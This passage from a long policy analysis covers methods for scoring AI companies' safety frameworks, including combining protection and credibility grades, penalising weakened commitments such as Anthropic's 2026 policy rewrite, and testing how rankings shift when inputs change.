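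Two experts also left the panel after the winter edition and one joined, and a few people with different priorities could easily move an average by a third of a grade. xAI's grade suggests that this kind of noise matters. It fell from D+ to D, even though both editions assessed a framework that xAI had last updated in August 2025. OpenAI's framework hadn't changed since April 2025 either, and it got a C+ both times.

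The institute has no fixed deduction for weakening a commitment. Each expert decides how much the change matters, and nobody outside the panel can find out how many points Anthropic lost for it. Separate credibility grades would at least show whether the experts trusted the company less than before.

### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last, said the index penalises developers of open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone can download and modify such a model, and Mistral argues that this lets businesses add the safety controls they need. It also argues that outside scrutiny of open models protects against a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

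This is a fair objection to some indicators. One covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once people have their own copies. But the objection doesn't explain the F for frameworks. Mistral could publish thresholds and say who decides on a release without changing how it distributes its models, and at the Seoul summit it promised to publish a framework.

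Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several experts on the panel share its concerns. Experts who worry about a risk usually know the most about it, so this isn't a reason to dismiss their grades. It would still be worth having a few sceptics on the panel and publishing how their grades differ.

A more specific problem is that two indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Answering the survey gives the public more information, but endorsing the statement is closer to agreeing with the institute's policy views. A company could reject the statement and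 still keep every safety commitment it has made.

### What happens when someone combines the grades

Many readers will want one number and may average the two grades. Suppose one company gets 100 for protection and 10 for credibility, and another gets 50 for both. The usual average, or arithmetic mean, puts the first company ahead, 55 to 50. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, puts it behind, 31.6 to 50. Taking the lower of the two scores puts it further behind, 10 to 50.

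The methods give different results because they allow different amounts of compensation, which is how far a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. With the arithmetic mean, one extra point of protection always makes up for losing one point of credibility. With the geometric mean, a point is worth more in the area where the company scores lower. If the lopsided company raised its credibility from 10 to 11, its protection could fall from 100 to about 91 without lowering the result. The minimum allows no compensation.

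| Company | Protection | Credibility | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided company | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 | 10 |
| Balanced company | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Developer A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52 | 30 |
| Developer B | 45 | 80 | 62.5 | 60 | 45 |

The arithmetic mean is a poor way to combine these two grades. A company certain to keep a promise that protects nobody would get 0 for protection and 100 for credibility, which averages 50. That ties it with the balanced company, which has a fair chance of doing something useful. The geometric mean gives the useless promise 0. But if the credibility score is a probability on a scale of 0 to 100 and the grader ignores fallbacks, the geometric mean ranks companies in the same order as multiplying stringency by probability, so grading the two separately doesn't change the ranking.

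Taking the minimum of the two scores suits cases where weakness in one area cancels out strength in the other. But raising the higher score doesn't change the result, so a company with scores of 100 and 10 would tie with one that has 20 and 10. The method also works only if the two scales match. If graders are generally harsher about credibility than about protection, the minimum for most companies will be their credibility score.

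The index shows how much information can be lost when a company's score is its lowest grade. Its experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. No company got a lower grade in any other domain. Ranking companies by their worst domain would tie Anthropic and OpenAI for first and six companies for last, with Meta no better than Mistral. The geometric mean has a similar problem if an F counts as zero, because a single F then makes the whole score zero. A grader could give an F a small positive value instead, but would have to justify the number.

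Alaga and colleagues write that a framework with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". Yet with an A worth 5 points and an F worth 0, it would average 3.6, between a C and a B, because the high grades would compensate too much for the two Fs. Such compensation is one of their reasons for not recommending an overall grade.

They also suggest, in a footnote, a formula for people who want one anyway:

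(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance).

Multiplying the category scores limits how much a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. Suppose two frameworks have the same assurance score, but the first has 4 for effectiveness and 2 for adherence, and the second has 2 and 4. They tie whatever weights the grader chooses. To make effectiveness count for more, the grader has to use the weights as exponents. Squaring effectiveness, for example, gives 4² × 2 = 32 for the first framework and 2² × 4 = 16 for the second.

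It would probably be better to leave assurance out of the product. A company that discloses little may still be protecting people well, and multiplying by a low assurance score treats missing information as proof of poor protection. The grader could report a wider range for that company instead.

### Separate ratings for climate pledges

In a *Nature Climate Change* study, Victor and others (2022) likewise had experts rate the ambition of national climate pledges separately from their credibility.

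Rating protection and credibility separately lets researchers check whether the two are correlated. More demanding promises may be less credible, but they could also be more credible if the companies that take safety most seriously both promise more and try harder to deliver. A combined rating can't distinguish these patterns. If more demanding promises proved more credible, scorecard designers would have less reason to worry about rewarding ambition.

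The method has two pitfalls for AI scorecards. An expert who admires a company may rate it highly on both questions, which would make ambition and credibility look more closely related than they are. Having different people answer each question would reduce this effect. The question also has to specify whether experts should rate ambition or protection, because a promise can be ambitious for a small company with little money and still protect people less than a routine promise from a large one.

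### What readers do with two grades

Separate grades show why a company did badly and let readers decide which quality matters more to them. A journalist asking whether a company can be trusted cares mostly about credibility, while a researcher looking for a model policy to copy cares mostly about protection. The company also learns more from two grades, since it can't fix a low credibility grade by rewriting the document.

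The drawback of separate grades is that a reader choosing between companies must decide how much reliability makes up for a weaker promise. Most readers are less able to judge this than the grader, who has spent months on the evidence.

Press coverage may also leave out one of the grades. Axios led its story on the summer index with the weakened safety commitments. It reported overall grades but not framework grades, so its readers didn't learn that Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks had received better grades than six months before. eWeek's headline, that no major lab had scored above a C+, was true but mentioned neither the weakened commitments nor the improved framework grades. A scorecard with only protection and credibility grades would be easier to report in full than one with six domains, though a journalist could still choose whichever grade made the better story.

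Alaga and colleagues expect that readers who aren't given an overall grade will combine the separate grades themselves and weight them equally, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, with all its faults. Although they advise against an overall grade, they therefore think it might be important to provide a rule for combining the grades. A grader could print the protection and credibility grades together at the top, in the same size, and put the rule below them with an example of two companies whose order the rule reverses.

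## Penalising commitments that are weakened or dropped

When a developer weakens a commitment, the grader should score the new text and print the old score beside it. It is harder to decide whether to deduct extra points for the change itself. An extra deduction gives companies a reason to explain themselves, but it can also punish a company for admitting that it won't keep a promise. Before choosing a rule, the grader has to find out what changed, which is slow when a company rewrites a whole policy or moves promises between documents.

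### Comparing two versions

The grader should save a copy of every version, because a company may not keep the old ones online. Anthropic, for example, promises only to keep the current version of its policy on its website. Its policy page (2026) also links to older versions, some with a redline, a copy with the edits marked. But the page has no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, so the grader has to compare that version with the previous one by hand.

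Most changes can be classified by comparing what the old and new texts allow. A change weakens a commitment if it allows something the old text forbade, and strengthens it if it forbids something the old text allowed. If it does neither, it is neutral. One update can include both weaker and stronger terms. In July 2026, Anthropic strengthened its commitments by requiring itself to disclose when it has redacted the public version of a Risk Report, but weakened them by allowing itself to share the complete report with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

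For each weaker change, the grader looks for a published reason and notes its date. The grader also counts the days to the nearest model release, or to any decision that the old text would have affected. The table does the first part of this for some of the changes to Anthropic's policy, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's version 3.4:

| Version | Change | Direction | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
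| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three | Weaker | Three months forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety tier before building models at the current one | Weaker | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats at this level don't depend on theft |
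| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready | Weaker | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Radiological and nuclear risks removed | Weaker | None in the policy |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None needed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Weaker | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

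Anthropic published long explanations of version 3.0, but GovAI points out that the new policy gives no reason for removing radiological and nuclear risks. A grader who marked the whole revision as "explained" would miss this, so graders have to check each change separately.

A change made a week before a promise comes due deserves a closer look than one made a year before. Anthropic's duty to define the next tier would have come due when it released Claude Opus 4, but the company dropped that duty 52 days earlier. Eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, and Claude Opus 4 was its first model to need that standard. This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to get the model out, since people naturally reread a rule when they are about to apply it and often notice its faults then.

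### What counts as an explanation

Graders could disagree for a long time about whether a reason is good enough. Two legal texts offer a minimum standard that is easier to apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for how good the justification must be. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Failing to publish a required document also counts as a violation.

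The EU's code of practice requires more detail. Signatories must include a changelog with every update to their framework, giving a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act itself sets the fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

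A scorecard could combine the two by treating a weakened commitment as explained if the company publicly gave a reason for that specific change within 30 days. This checks only that a reason exists, so the grader should still say whether it is convincing.

The legal duty may not cover the document the grader is reading. Anthropic says in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. If the law's duty to justify changes applies only to those frameworks, Anthropic could weaken its voluntary policy without having to give California a reason. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy and says that nothing in it limits how the company uses models internally. Graders should therefore track both documents and apply the 30-day test to the voluntary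 one even if no law requires it.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

Some of the most important revisions change only a few words. In a 2025 revision that Stelling and colleagues examine, xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework's passage on external testing. If the original commitment scored 60 for stringency, a grader who halves the score for the hedge would give the new version 30, and a grader who reads it strictly would give it 0.

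Google DeepMind's framework lost detail between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Detail gives outsiders something to check, so losing it usually weakens a commitment even if the company's intentions haven't changed. But precise rules can go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic removed some specific testing requirements, including one to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities. Instead, it had to match the effort it expected from a potential attacker. That could mean more testing or less, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a percentage. Anthropic explained that particular methods may become outdated as research advances, so a grader could at least judge whether the added flexibility justified making the commitment harder to check.

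Stelling and colleagues conclude that some commitments seem to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish this from sensible adaptation when a company publishes no change log. Announcing additions to a framework doesn't explain any removals. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the 30-day test can only indicate how a scorecard should treat those revisions, not whether the companies broke the law.

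### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause promise

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is a harder case because the company gave extensive reasons for a large change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 doesn't contain this promise.

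Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company that pauses may achieve little if the others carry on. Anthropic argues that such a pause could even increase the danger, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

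Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also found it "overly rigid" to list the exact protections for abilities that no model has yet. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security for a model's weights.

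The collective action argument is the strongest of these, but it is partly a forecast about competitors, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing it. It also doesn't explain every change. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have weakened its competitive position much.

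Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that people who use or steal the model won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
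| Significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and propose ways to detect such threats early | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security that can stop states from stealing the model |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | Attempt ambitious security research, monitor all critical development work and publish the findings | Also show that insiders, including the chief executive, can't misuse the model and that it has no dangerous goals |

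Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

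### How much protection the rewrite removed

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in their GovAI assessment that the old promise had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor that had reached, or was about to reach, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy therefore started with strong protection that Anthropic could reduce, while the new one starts with weaker protection and requires Anthropic to increase it only in certain situations.

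The loss is smaller if the old promise already had an escape clause, such as the competitor clause scored earlier. With 80 points for full safeguards, 40 for lowered ones and a 50% chance that the clause applies, the old promise was worth 60. If there is a 20% chance that one of the two situations for delay will occur, the new one is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48. The rewrite then lowers the score by 12 points, whereas a grader who forgot the escape clause would put the loss at 32. These probabilities are invented, but a grader has to choose some to score either version.

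Williams and Freund first reacted quite negatively but became more positive as they studied the details. Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place, and they had never thought the company likely to pause. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. On balance, they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that the company won't follow. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. The Future of Life Institute counted four companies with weakened pause promises, but this doesn't show that the others were copying Anthropic.

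In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. They can both be right, because a promise with an escape clause can still mislead people, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't correct the impression. If a grader can name the people who relied on the promise, the calculation should include the harm to them.

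### After the rewrite

Anthropic had issued four more versions by July 2026. It described most of the changes in version 3.1 as clarifications, including a statement that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In version 3.4, it went a little further, saying it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. These statements make a pause sound more likely, but Anthropic could ignore them without breaking a promise, so they shouldn't raise its stringency score.

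The threshold for automated AI research is harder to classify. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. That excludes some cases that a reader of the February text might have included. But the policy now also counts a doubling in the rate of progress that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, which can trigger the threshold sooner. A grader could reasonably record the first change as a weakening and the second as a strengthening.

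The timing matters because Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July 2026, and the models it had on 15 July may already have crossed the threshold. METR considers this plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. When a result is this close, the grader should publish the answer under both definitions.

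On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The latest version on its policy page at the time was 3.4. Under version 2.2, reaching a threshold like this would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place or pause, unless it used the escape clause. Version 3.4 requires it to carry out its own listed plans. The commitment it dropped in February could therefore have applied less than nine months later.

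On 30 November, Dario Amodei nonetheless announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

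The delay doesn't restore the dropped promise, because Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay and could change either. But it is evidence about the fallback, and a grader who assumed in February that the company would never slow down voluntarily should now assign a higher probability to a voluntary slowdown. The delay also slightly weakens Anthropic's argument for the rewrite, since the company evidently thought a short delay was acceptable without its competitors agreeing to one.

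### Four ways to score a cut from 80 to 50

Suppose a developer cuts a commitment's stringency from 80 to 50. Scorecards could handle this in four ways:

| Rule | Without a published reason | With a published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score the new text only | 50 | 50 |
| Also deduct half the loss if the developer gives no reason | 35 | 50 |
| Lower the probability for the developer's other commitments | 50, and the others lose points | 50, and the others may lose fewer points |
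| Flag the change without a deduction | 50, marked "80 until March, no reason given" | 50, marked "80 until March", with a link to the reason |

SaferAI uses the first rule, and Stelling and colleagues discuss some of the weakened commitments separately. The Future of Life Institute leaves the matter to its experts. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute publishes a fixed deduction for unexplained changes or a formula for lowering the probability that other commitments will be kept.

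Rescoring is simple and treats every company alike, but readers can't see from a score of 50 that it used to be 80. Comparing editions of the scorecard doesn't always help, because the scoring method may have changed too. SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in 2025 than in its first ratings in October 2024, but it had stopped counting research papers in between, so some of the fall may come from the new method. Raters would have to score the old and new texts with the same criteria to separate the effect of the new method from any weakening of the commitments.

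The deduction needs a rule for commitments that are weakened in small steps. Suppose a developer's score falls from 80 to 70, then 60, then 50, with no explanation for any of the cuts. If the grader compares each version only with the one before, the last 10-point drop brings a 5-point deduction, for a final score of 45. A single unexplained cut from 80 to 50 would have brought a 15-point deduction and a score of 35. The grader can prevent this by comparing the current text with the strongest version from the past two or three years.

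Lowering the probability for other commitments treats the cut as evidence about the company. The developer that had kept three of four promises had an estimated probability of 0.57. If the withdrawn promise counts as another broken one, the estimate falls to (5 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.53, and another commitment with a stringency of 60 drops from 34 points to 32. Partial credit doesn't work here because counting the cut as five-eighths of a kept promise (50/80) would raise the estimate slightly to 0.575, making the developer look more reliable for having weakened its promise.

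The grader should lower the probability only for similar commitments, since a company that drops a promise to pause may still publish every report on time.

Flagging weakened or dropped commitments is the easiest rule to apply, and companies can make it easier still by keeping a record of their original commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives completed or modified safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. The archive lists the target date of January 2027, the company's moderate confidence in meeting it, and the completion date of October 2026. If developers did this for every commitment, a grader could check most revisions in minutes. However, many readers look only at the score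 and would miss the flag.

If a scorecard grades protection and credibility separately, it is probably best to rescore protection, flag every commitment that is weakened or dropped, and lower the credibility grade when the change is unexplained. The designers of a scorecard that publishes one number have to decide whether a deduction on top of the rescoring is worth its side effects.

### What a deduction does to honest companies

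A developer that has always promised 50 would score 50, while one that cut its promise from 80 to 50 without explanation would score 35. But both now promise the public the same protection, so both should get a protection score of 50. The unexplained cut affects how far people can trust the developer's next promise, so it belongs in the credibility grade.

The company that once promised 80 may also have protected people better in the past. If it kept its promise for two years and scored 35 in the third, it averages 65 over the three years, ahead of the company that stayed at 50. But this defence applies only to promises that were in force. If a company drops a promise to pause before anything triggers it, the promise may have prevented no harm, except by pushing the company to prepare.

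A penalty may also discourage companies from correcting mistakes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Penalising this heavily would give companies a reason to hide small failures and keep bad rules. Exempting explained changes from the deduction removes much of this problem.

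The scorecard's treatment of promises that companies don't revise matters even more. Suppose a company has only a 0.1 chance of keeping a promise scored at 80, but a 0.8 chance of keeping one scored at 50. A scorecard that takes promises at face value gives the company 80 if it leaves the first promise in place and 50 if it honestly switches to the second, or 35 with the deduction. A scorecard that multiplies each score by the chance of the promise being kept gives 8 for the first promise and 40 for the second, or 28 with the deduction. The company then scores higher by revising, even without an explanation. Deductions therefore do the most harm on face-value scorecards, where a company already loses points for being honest.

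A company can still score higher by being vague. If a developer writes from the start that it "may" provide protection worth 80, and the grader halves the score for the hedge, it gets 40. A company that firmly promised the same protection and later cut it to 50 without a reason gets 35. A smaller deduction for the cut fixes this example. The company that made the firm promise stays ahead as long as the deduction is less than a third of the 30 points it lost, since a deduction of exactly 10 would leave both companies at 40. Deducting a quarter of the loss, for instance, leaves it with 42.5.

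Graders may also make the opposite mistake and forgive a real loss of protection because the company explained it well. To prevent this, a good reason should cancel only the extra deduction, and the commitment should still be rescored. Even if Anthropic's argument about competitors is good, the public has lost a promise to pause, so the protection score has to fall by as much as that promise had added to it. The grader can also write down what evidence would show that the reason is wrong. For Anthropic, such evidence would include several competitors adopting similar safeguards while Anthropic still declined to commit to its own recommendations.

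A scorecard that both deducts points and lowers the probability can penalise the same event twice. Suppose the developer cuts the commitment to 50 without giving a reason, and the grader lowers the probability of keeping it from 0.57 to 0.53. The discounted score falls from about 29 to 27. Deducting half the loss as well lowers the 50 to 35, and the discounted score to about 19. If both adjustments represent lost trust, the grader has to choose one, preferably the lower probability, because later evidence can correct it. A separate deduction is defensible only as a penalty for not explaining the cut. It should then be removed as soon as the developer publishes its reason, while the lower probability should stay until the developer has kept other promises of the same kind.

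## Testing whether the scoring rule changes the ranking

A grader can test a scorecard by comparing it with other scorecards, recalculating it under different rules, and changing each uncertain input to see which companies swap places. For eight large developers, multiplying SaferAI's framework scores by a rough measure of follow-through reverses the order of two pairs and breaks a tie, but small errors in the inputs could undo all three changes.

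### Google DeepMind and Meta

SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch (2025) scores Google DeepMind far higher, 21% to 5%. (Stelling and colleagues quote 20% and 5%, probably from a different update.) The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) also puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, 1.76 to 1.06, and Google DeepMind stayed ahead in the next two editions.

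Google DeepMind and Meta are almost tied on SaferAI's scorecard. Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment, and Meta leads on the other three dimensions. If a grader raised the weight of risk treatment from a quarter to a third and weighted the other three equally, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta. The order therefore matters less than the size of the gap, which is much larger on AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind scores about four times as high as Meta.

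AI Lab Watch also ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, while SaferAI scores OpenAI 13 points higher. But the two scorecards agree on the order of 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies they share.

### How AI Lab Watch scores companies

Zach Stein-Perlman lists actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, groups them into seven categories, and scores each company from public information. He weights each item by how much it currently matters for safety and how much it reveals about a company. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. The scores below date from 13 July 2025, so they don't cover changes companies made in 2026.

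| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to Google DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming (a model secretly working around safety measures to gain power) | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
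| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Overall | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16.4 |

Companies earn most of the credit for what they do. Some categories also reward preparation for dangers that haven't arrived yet, so a good plan can earn points. Stein-Perlman keeps a separate list of companies' promises. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, a post about the earlier version of the site, describes that list as "not connected to the scorecard". He argues in the same post that companies should announce good actions as well as take them, partly because announcing an action makes a company more likely to follow through. He also wants companies to show that they are doing what they announced.

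Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the new version, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Replying to someone else, Stein-Perlman said that the numbers are much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. That seems right for a reader who wants to find the weak spots quickly. But the percentages don't measure a share of harm prevented, so it would be a mistake to multiply them by a probability.

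### Whether scope explains the gap

Stelling and colleagues say their ranking differs from those of other scorecards because they score only explicit commitments in frameworks, while the others also count things like safety research and model cards. They credit Meta with clearer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They think the scorecards measure different things and don't contradict each other.

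This accounts for much of the gap on AI Lab Watch, where almost half of Google DeepMind's lead comes from risk assessment, meaning the tests companies actually run. Google DeepMind would still lead by 15% to 1% if the research category were removed and the other weights scaled up to compensate.

The explanation fits the Future of Life Institute's grades less well. The institute grades frameworks as a separate domain, and in summer 2025 Google DeepMind and Meta both got a D+ in it, so Google DeepMind's overall lead came from other domains, as Stelling and colleagues would predict. But in the winter edition, Google DeepMind got a C+ for its framework and Meta got a D+. By summer 2026 the gap had shrunk, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-.

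The Future of Life Institute's own grading sheets make the winter result more puzzling. Its *Risk Identification* (2025), which uses SaferAI's numbering, gave Meta 33% and Google DeepMind 17%, and its *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave them 36% and 31%. Those sheets date from July 2025 and cover only part of each framework, so later revisions, the remaining criteria or a different reading by the experts could have produced the winter grades. Differences in scope can't fully explain the result, though. Graders from both organisations would have to score the same passages to find out more.

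### Eight companies under three rules

Eight of the companies that SaferAI scored also appear in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The table uses SaferAI's scores to measure stringency and that paper's scores as a rough stand-in for the probability of fulfilment. The geometric mean treats that probability as a score out of 100.

| Company | Stringency | Probability | Product | Geometric mean | Rank at face value | Rank by product |
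|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 0.80 | 27.2 | 52.2 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 0.83 | 27.5 | 52.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 21 | 0.67 | 14.0 | 37.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 0.77 | 15.3 | 39.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 0.73 | 13.2 | 36.3 | 5= | 5 |
| Amazon | 18 | 0.67 | 12.0 | 34.6 | 5= | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 28.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 18.6 | 8 | 8 |

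OpenAI passes Anthropic, Google DeepMind passes Meta, and Microsoft passes Amazon. The geometric mean always gives the same order as the product, so it doesn't count as a second check. The arithmetic mean would also put Microsoft (45.7) ahead of Meta (43.8), because it gives more credit for reliability when the promise is weak.

This is an illustration and shouldn't be used to rank the companies. The White House promises differ from those in the frameworks, and many are easier to keep. The White House scores cover evidence published by the end of 2024, while SaferAI scored later documents, including Anthropic's policy of May 2025. SaferAI's scores also measure how fully a framework describes its processes, which isn't quite the same as stringency.

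The White House scores aren't really probabilities either. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point when it had published enough evidence that it had done what the item required. A zero can therefore mean that a company did the work but said nothing about it. Companies that make no audio or image models still got full marks for watermarking (marking AI-generated content to make it recognisable). All eight companies in the table scored 100% on watermarking, and removing the four watermarking items leaves the order by product unchanged.

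Choosing a different commitment would matter much more. On protecting model weights, Microsoft scored 67% and Meta 0%. Using those figures as the probabilities would make Microsoft's product 12 and Meta's zero, although Meta may just not have published its security practices. A grader discounting a promise about security should look at security promises, but the evidence on those is the thinnest.

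### Moving each probability by 0.2

Since the probabilities are so rough, the next test is to raise and lower each one by 0.2, without going above 1, while leaving the other seven unchanged.

| Company | Product with 0.2 less | Product with 0.2 more | Companies it can swap places with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.9 | 33.0 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 20.4 | 34.0 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 11.3 | 19.3 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
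| Meta | 9.8 | 18.2 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Microsoft | 9.6 | 16.8 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Amazon | 8.4 | 15.6 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| NVIDIA | 4.8 | 11.2 | None |
| Cohere | 1.9 | 5.1 | None |

Seven of the 28 pairs can change places: OpenAI with Anthropic, and every pair among the four companies in the middle. If one company's probability is 0.2 too low and another's is 0.2 too high, four more pairs can change. NVIDIA could then overtake Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, and Cohere could overtake NVIDIA. Even then, none of the other six could catch OpenAI or Anthropic.

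An error that affects every company equally changes the ranking much less. Lowering all eight probabilities by 0.2 doesn't change the order. Raising them all by 0.2 changes only the top pair, because OpenAI's probability reaches the limit of 1. This is mildly reassuring, since some of the likely errors are shared. For example, if the White House promises were easier to keep than the framework promises, all eight probabilities would be too high.

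Publishing this result honestly would mean putting the companies in groups, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle, and NVIDIA and Cohere below them. A grader can also let readers run the test themselves. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, 15 researchers scored company policies against 42 practices set out by the British government, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each practice. They put the scores in an open spreadsheet, where anyone can change them and see the new totals.

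### Break-even probabilities

Instead of trying several values, a grader can calculate the exact probability at which two companies tie. Without fallbacks, Developer A ties with Developer B when

p(A) × 90 = 0.8 × 45 = 36,

so p(A) = 36 / 90 = 0.4. A's estimate of 0.3 rests on ten past promises, so keeping one more of them would have brought A level.

The same calculation for B gives 27 / 45 = 0.6, so B stays ahead while its probability is above 0.6. Both estimates could also be slightly wrong at once. A's promise is twice as stringent as B's, so A ranks first whenever its probability is more than half of B's. For example, at 0.36 for A and 0.7 for B, A leads 32.4 to 31.5. Adding the earlier fallbacks of 30 for A and 10 for B lowers A's break-even point to about 0.13, so a grader has to recalculate the break-even point whenever the formula changes.

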